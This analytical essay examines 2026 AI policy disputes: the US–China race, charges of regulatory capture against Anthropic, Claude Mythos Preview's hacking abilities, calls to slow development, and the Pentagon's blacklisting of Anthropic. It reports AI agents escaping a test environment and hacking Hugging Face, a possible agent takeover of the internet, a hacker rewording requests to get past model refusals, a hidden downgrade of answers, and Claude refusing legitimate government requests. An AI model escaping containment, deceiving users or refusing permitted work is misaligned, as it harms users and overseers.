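China's official goal is to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The Chinese government already uses AI to monitor and control Muslim minorities. The Zhousidun dataset suggests that at least some Chinese developers are preparing for a naval war with the United States. All of this evidence has sources other than American companies with a commercial interest.

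Chinese companies' focus on efficiency and practical uses, the critics' best evidence, may be a result of American export controls that have left them short of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer chips and less money. If so, their restraint could end once they can get enough chips. Official plans are also limited evidence, because a government with a secret AGI programme would not describe it in a public strategy.

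Waiting for proof could be dangerous. Data centres and power stations take years to build, and American analysts underestimated the Soviet missile build-up for much of the 1960s. If AI research does speed itself up, a country that recognised its mistake six months late might be unable to recover. But caution is also an argument against racing, which makes an irreversible accident with an uncontrollable AI system more likely. The threat of a Chinese victory is therefore a reason to prepare, but it isn't enough to determine whether that should mean more chips, better defences against cyberattack, joint safety research with China or fewer rules for American companies.

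### Evidence that would separate the two views

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the advocates of racing expect different things to happen, and outsiders could observe most of them:

| Question | If China is racing and a lead is decisive | If the race is largely a fiction |
|---|---|---|
| What does Beijing do with the country's chips? | Concentrates them in a few AGI projects | Leaves them spread across companies and industries |
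| Do Chinese laboratories publish their best models? | They stop as the models become more powerful | They continue, to win users |
| What happens if the chip shortage eases? | Spending on the largest models jumps | Most of the extra chips go to practical uses |
| What happens to the American lead as AI does more of the research? | It grows | Rivals keep catching up within months |

The evidence so far mostly supports the critics' view of China's behaviour. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubted that a race had begun, and in a later paper with Rendall they noted the absence of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The question about the American lead is still open, because AI has only recently begun to do a large share of AI research. If the lead stayed at a few months while that share rose, that would be good evidence against the dominance doctrine.

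The companies also hold internal forecasts, which would show how far behind they really think Chinese laboratories are, and records of past safety tests, which would show how many weeks each test delayed a release. If a company tells Congress that China is about to overtake it while telling investors that its lead is secure, legislators could compare the two statements, as the courts eventually did with the two versions of General DeWitt's report.

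## AI companies' warnings about their own models

American AI companies also warn about dangers from their own products. Critics say they do this to attract customers, to control who may use the most capable models, or to obtain rules that burden their rivals. By contrast, AT&T warned about other companies' telephone equipment and vouched for its own. An AI company that calls its own model dangerous could scare off customers or provoke a ban, but it also advertises the model's abilities, because a model that can break into a bank's computers can probably write the bank's software too.

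The accusation goes back at least to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt and complained that they could not check OpenAI's results. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fears look exaggerated now, but OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment, and it gave up control of the model within the year. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2, co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and is its chief executive.

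### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had just backed California's SB 53, a law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. No other major AI company publicly supported the bill, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". He said the company would have preferred a federal standard, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help the whole industry.

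In August 2026, after leaving the adviser's post, Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast he co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) sets out his argument that Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that the rules then eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Sacks compared the resulting agency to a DMV, a state office where Americans queue for driving licences, and said it would hold the United States back against China.

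Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing rather than regulation. Kahn sided with him, noting that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000. That comparison is weak because opening a restaurant costs a tiny fraction of what building a leading AI model costs. Only a few companies can compete at the frontier, so a badly designed rule could remove a large share of them.

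Sacks also has interests at stake. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that he is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Lighter rules could benefit such companies. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't refute either Sacks's charge or Anthropic's warnings.

The charge that Anthropic is fear-mongering to achieve regulatory capture can be tested. If it wants capture, it should favour rules that burden its rivals more than itself. If it is fear-mongering, its claims should not hold up when outsiders check them. Only one of these may be true, since a company could tell the truth about a danger and then propose a remedy that mostly protects its sales. Even a proven attempt at capture would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which also requires that policy shifted in the industry's favour. In November 2026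 Amodei was still only proposing a federal law.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison 2026). It also said the model could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz 2026). Anthropic expected attackers to gain these abilities before long, and it wanted to give defenders a head start.

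Anthropic did this through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing*. The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Ordinary customers, most software companies and most independent security researchers did not. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was not a named partner, but Google, another rival, was. Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic.

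Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The programme could therefore bring in large customers, but Anthropic gave up any revenue from selling the model to everyone else.

The restriction also made the claims harder to check. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The sceptic complained that outsiders could not try the model and did not know how much help people had given it.

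### What outside tests found

The British government's AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one set of tests, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

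The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute, which had no stake in Anthropic's sales, therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined all the public evidence it could find. It treated finding vulnerabilities separately from exploiting them, because an attacker has to do both.

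To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

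The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners were spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, heavily audited software on which the maintainers had already used several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools.

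Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were not just "hype". It thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgments about which flaws mattered. This supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploiting flaws, but only partly supports its claim about finding them. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported third-party tests suggesting that a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was just as good at both tasks. If so, Mythos Preview was less unusual than its publicity implied, but the danger was no smaller, because two companies could now build such a model.

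### Whether restricting access was justified

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that restrictions like these concentrate power because a few companies and officials decide who gets the most capable models. According to the paper, everyone else loses the benefits and any chance to examine the models, and governments spend money and attention on keeping models away from attackers when they could be repairing vulnerable software. The paper also argues that restriction can't work for long, citing an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the frontier. Counting from April 2026, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and January 2027.

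Anthropic agreed that its head start would be short. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The case for restriction depends on what defenders do in that time. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day. An open-weight release would also have been irreversible, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

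But a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking and patching were now the bottleneck. A restriction would achieve little before other models catch up if it uncovered thousands of flaws but most stayed unpatched. The Stimson Center would therefore fund patching first. It grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, so it disagrees with Anthropic mainly about what should happen next.

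By June 2026, ordinary hackers no longer needed a frontier model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man in Addis Ababa who used two older models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, OpenAI's model flagged one violation and Anthropic's flagged nine, and he got around these by rewording his requests. Uren thinks the man could have done the same with a free model running on his own computer. Uren's claim that the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals is "unwinnable" is persuasive for this kind of hacking. But the open-weight models he discusses were still worse than the frontier models at finding and exploiting new flaws, the ability Anthropic was trying to withhold.

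On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to a weaker model. The system notified users when this happened, but if it suspected distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers), it gave them the weaker model's answers without notice. Researchers protested that this hampered open-source work and misled users. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later.

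The hidden switch fits Sacks's charge better than anything else Anthropic did with these models. Distillation helps rivals catch up cheaply, so blocking it protects Anthropic's business. Blocking it also has a security purpose, because someone could copy dangerous skills into a model without safeguards, and secrecy may have made the block harder to evade. But a danger from hackers does not justify secretly giving researchers worse answers. Later Mythos models, which lack some of Fable's safeguards, remained limited to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

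### The September 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share code. Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary.

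On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason he gave was that AI was increasingly doing the work of building better AI, whose capabilities could exceed people's ability to control it. The other was that a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

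He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. He did not want companies to stop training models. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also asked for a law requiring tests of frontier models, government power to block unsafe ones, and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

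Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres, so his support is weaker evidence than it looks. Berkowitz also quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic.

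Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". But he also asked when the leaders of any industry had requested rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If Trump was right about the effect of the rules, Sacks can't be right that Anthropic would profit from them.

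Other politicians thought the companies had asked for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a treaty to pause AI. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for developers, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

Critics also suspected financial motives, which they inferred from who might benefit. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes as a source of commercial tension. A warning that AI will soon be immensely powerful might attract investors, but a promise to develop it more slowly might put them off. The Breakthrough Journal reports another theory, that the leaders wanted an excuse to cut their huge spending on a race nobody could win.

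### How the rules would affect large and small developers

The companies' written proposals are better evidence than their slogans. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The table applies this rule to four invented developers:

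| Developer | Largest training run | AI revenue per year | AI research spending per year | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 10²³ operations | None | $20 million | No |
| Start-up with a large model | 3 × 10²⁵ | $100 million | $600 million | No |
| Start-up with rich investors and no product yet | 3 × 10²⁵ | None | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Leading AI company | 8 × 10²⁵ | $40 billion | $20 billion | Yes |

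Covered developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months, engage an outside evaluator, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic would have to meet all of these requirements and most start-ups would have to meet none, which contradicts the simple version of Sacks's charge.

A subtler version of the argument still holds. If compliance costs $20 million a year regardless of a company's size, it takes 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but only 0.03% from one earning $65 billion, Anthropic's annual rate in August 2026. WIRED notes that a handful of promising start-ups could cross the thresholds, because building a competitive frontier model now costs billions. These start-ups are the companies most likely to challenge Anthropic.

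A slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead. If one company leads its nearest rival by four months, delaying both by three months preserves that lead, while delaying only the leader cuts it to one month. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies may not agree to a slowdown otherwise, but it means that the leaders would give up little to one another. Heck's request for chip controls, which Anthropic had also sought in 2025, fits the charge more directly, though it also has a security rationale.

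Anthropic's position on state laws and lawsuits is evidence against the idea that it warns about its own models to gain protection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed federal rules that included speed limits on AI that improves itself. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want federal rules to limit state laws and to shield it from lawsuits.

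OpenAI's proposal from June looks more self-serving in this respect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI had specified how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to measure the risks or choose the assessors. If Congress adopted only the finished parts, OpenAI would be free of state rules before the federal checks were working.

### Warnings that cost the companies something

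A company that warns only to sell its products can be expected to avoid disclosures that make them look unsafe. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in August it said some of its largest training runs were still on hold. It also said its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own rules. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen cited OpenAI's disclosures in demanding that it withdraw Astra from public use if it could not guarantee the model's safety. OpenAI may have had little choice about revealing the attack, because another company was the victim, but it had more choice about the warning on Astra.

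Anthropic's warnings may have hurt the company. In June the government restricted foreign access to its newest models, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew them for all users. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* quoted an official as saying that a company can't tell people its product "might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay away. This harm is only modest evidence that the warnings were sincere, since Anthropic may not have foreseen it.

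Better evidence comes from Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's essay and left the industry. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he said neither company was acting responsibly, but also that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had no apparent reason to flatter his former employers, so his account counts against the theory that they invented the fear to make money.

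A sincere warning can still be wrong, but some warnings have support from outside the AI companies. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned in June that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. These agencies have an interest in people taking hacking seriously but none in Anthropic's sales, and the British tests support their warning.

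Amodei's forecast about the internet is much less well supported. The Breakthrough Journal's writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, point out that OpenAI had disabled its usual safeguards before the Hugging Face attack and had given the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured test environment. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in products on sale with reasonable safeguards. Amodei answers that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that the next agents will be more capable.

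The 6-to-12-month period he gave falls between March and September 2027. He wrote only that such a takeover "could" be possible by then, and gave no probability. Khanna publicly asked him to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Without a probability, the absence of a takeover in 2027 would not show whether he had exaggerated.

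## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier whose products could endanger government systems. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Critics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to gain power, and Anthropic now accused the government of much the same. A federal judge in California agreed with the company in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law.

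### What a designation does

The older of the two laws, Section 3252, dates from 2011. Congress feared that enemies could attack military networks through the companies that supplied them. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons, without the hearing that contractors normally get first. It gives the secretary no power over other agencies, or over contractors' business outside those systems.

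The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its Section 4713 applies across federal procurement, and a designation under it could extend to civilian agencies after a review. Hegseth used both laws in letters signed on the same day, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government had never before publicly designated an American company under such laws.

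### The contract dispute

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude Gov to be used for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

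That autumn the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI made far more surveillance possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the demand was not aimed only at Anthropic.

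| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he will designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or may use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology |
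| About an hour later | Hegseth orders the designation and bars military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic |
| 2 March | Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, signs off a four-page risk memorandum |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal designation |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a deal. Anthropic receives notice of its designation |

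Trump issued his order more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal".

### The four-page memorandum

Michael's memorandum was the only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation. Pentagon rules assign such analysis to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganisations had given his office this responsibility for AI, but he had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei, so he was assessing a company he was in a dispute with. The file also contained a background report on Anthropic by an outside firm, dated two days after the ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that Michael described.

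| Claim in the memorandum | What the court record showed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it |
| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data | Deployed models do not change. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use |
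| Claude is a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models |
| Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions | Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to their limits |
| Anthropic questioned the use of Claude in a military operation | An executive had raised it with a software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection |
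| Anthropic had become hostile in the press | Amodei had publicly criticised the Pentagon's position |

Two Anthropic executives, who were not neutral, provided the evidence about deployed models. The Pentagon controlled the systems and was auditing them for tampering, but it offered nothing to contradict their account. On 17 March, Michael still told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger from future updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

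The remaining possibility was that Anthropic might secretly alter a new model before delivering it, which testing cannot rule out. If a hidden fault appears on one prompt in 100,000, testers who try 10,000 random prompts have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Fortune (2026) reported that at a hearing in July, the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them.

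That argument applies to every company that sells large AI models to the Pentagon, since all of them could tamper with their models. Only intent could set Anthropic apart, and Michael's evidence of intent was that the company had refused contract terms, asked about an operation and criticised the Pentagon in public. He did not explain why a company that openly refused to do something would then resort to sabotage.

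His complaint about telephone calls is more substantial, because a commander under attack may not have time to call a company and ask for an exception. But he was objecting to the contract Anthropic offered, and the Pentagon could have addressed that by buying from another company.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered.

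Lin based her conclusion about the memorandum partly on the fact that Michael produced it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government replied that officials may favour an outcome before they begin the formal process, and cited a case in which the Supreme Court had accepted this. But in that case the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering. Lin inferred that the Pentagon had created its record "after the fact to justify the foreordained conclusion".

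She also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a law for compelling supplies essential to national security. Michael was still negotiating the day after the designation. He emailed Anthropic asking it to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a clause about collecting data, according to court exhibits quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

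This evidence is strong but not conclusive. The Pentagon could have wanted Claude and distrusted Anthropic without contradicting itself. But forcing a suspected saboteur to supply new models would have given the company both a motive and an opportunity to sabotage them, and changing a contract's wording would not stop a company willing to tamper with its product in secret.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds:

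- *Retaliation*: the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had not shown that it would have done the same without the criticism.
- *Due process*: Anthropic had no notice of the allegations and no chance to answer them before the penalties took effect, although nothing urgent prevented this. It could have corrected the mistake about deployed models.
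- *The statute*: Section 3252 is about covert acts by an adversary, which do not include openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not do, and the wrong official had assessed the risk.

The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. Lin found that the designation was also arbitrary and that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

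Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using the company's products. It also lost all its claims against a few agencies that had done nothing to carry out the order. Lin rejected one claim against five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

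### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the contract dispute.

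The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously" add an unwanted function to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", at the end of such a list, must also imply malice. Katsas gave the word a neutral meaning, "arrange, operate, or control", and held that only Anthropic's conduct mattered, not its reasons, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

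On this reading, a supplier can be a risk simply because it controls how a product works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, although he did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". The government had dropped its claim about deployed models in this case too, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

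Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern. Claude had refused some government users' requests, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The refusals in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. These refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov, but they show that a model's training can obstruct legitimate government work without anyone intending harm.

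The majority accepted that the war justified acting quickly, and noted that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards. It held that any procedural errors were harmless because hearing from Anthropic earlier "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This may be correct, but one would also expect it if Hegseth had made up his mind before he saw an assessment.

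On free speech, the majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation, and attributed the designation to the company's refusal of an essential contract term. The ultimatum supports this view, since Hegseth demanded on 24 February that Anthropic accept his terms, not that it stop speaking out. Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty. Lin had already answered this argument by noting that Hegseth made his threat only after the dispute had reached the press. She added that the government's remaining fear, secret changes to a future model, would have existed even if Anthropic had signed.

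Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Law & Crime, *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*). She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In her view, Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

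The text partly supports Katsas, because "maliciously" applies to only one item in the list. But every company arranges and controls the product it designs, so his definition has no obvious limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether it would cover a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service because the government has not paid. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

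### Why the courts reached different results

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Disputed words | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's public order and the designation | The designation |
| Evidence | The Pentagon's file, sworn statements from both sides and Michael's email of 4 March | The record of the designation, including news reports that Anthropic had submitted |
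| Test for the Pentagon's reasoning | Deferential: was it arbitrary, contrary to the evidence or unlawful? | Largely the same |
| Finding on urgency | None shown | The Iran war justified speed |
| Finding on motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

Anthropic (2026) petitioned the D.C. Circuit on much the same grounds it argued in California: retaliation, an arbitrary decision, lack of evidence, improper procedure and excess of authority. The formal standard of review therefore explains little of the disagreement.

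The wording of the two laws explains more of the difference between the rulings. Katsas distinguished Lin's ruling by arguing that "adversary" implies hostile conduct, while "any person" does not. A company that openly restricts its product could therefore be a risk under one law but not the other.

But this cannot explain the different findings on motive, since the same secretary issued both designations on the same day in the same dispute. The findings may differ partly because Lin was also reviewing the public orders of 27 February, which contain the clearest evidence of retaliation. The rest of the difference seems to come from how much each court trusted the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit judges deferred to the military in wartime, as the Supreme Court did in *Korematsu*. Lin accepted that courts owed the government deference, then compared its reasons with its own emails, dates and court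 filings.

The Pentagon put its whole file on the public docket, whereas the evidence for the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models was not made public in this way. The file shows that the memorandum came after Hegseth's announcement, which makes this an unusually well-documented case of alleged after-the-fact justification. Lin found that the security rationale was a pretext, but the D.C. Circuit ruling leaves the question unsettled in the courts.

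### Whether an army can depend on such a supplier

The best argument for the Pentagon, which does not depend on the memorandum's claims about sabotage, is that soldiers have to know in advance what their equipment will do. If Anthropic trained a model to refuse autonomous killing, the model might also be slow to follow a lawful order to shoot down a missile, and the soldiers would find out only when the missile was in the air. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, also answer to voters for military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed a brief for the government.

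This is a good reason to buy from another company, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. It may also be a reason to keep Claude out of weapons systems that other contractors build, since the Pentagon does not choose all the software in those systems. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal adequately with subcontractors. Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and Lin thought existing rules could probably handle it.

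Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February barred the Department of Veterans Affairs from using Claude and barred any company that sells boots to the army from using it for payroll. Even if the Pentagon was right about reliability, its argument does not justify these restrictions, which went far beyond the threat.

The broad penalties were also useful to the Pentagon in bargaining, because other AI companies could see what might happen if they refused its terms. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, although employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic had a financial reason to present a commercial dispute as one about free speech, since it estimated that the restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

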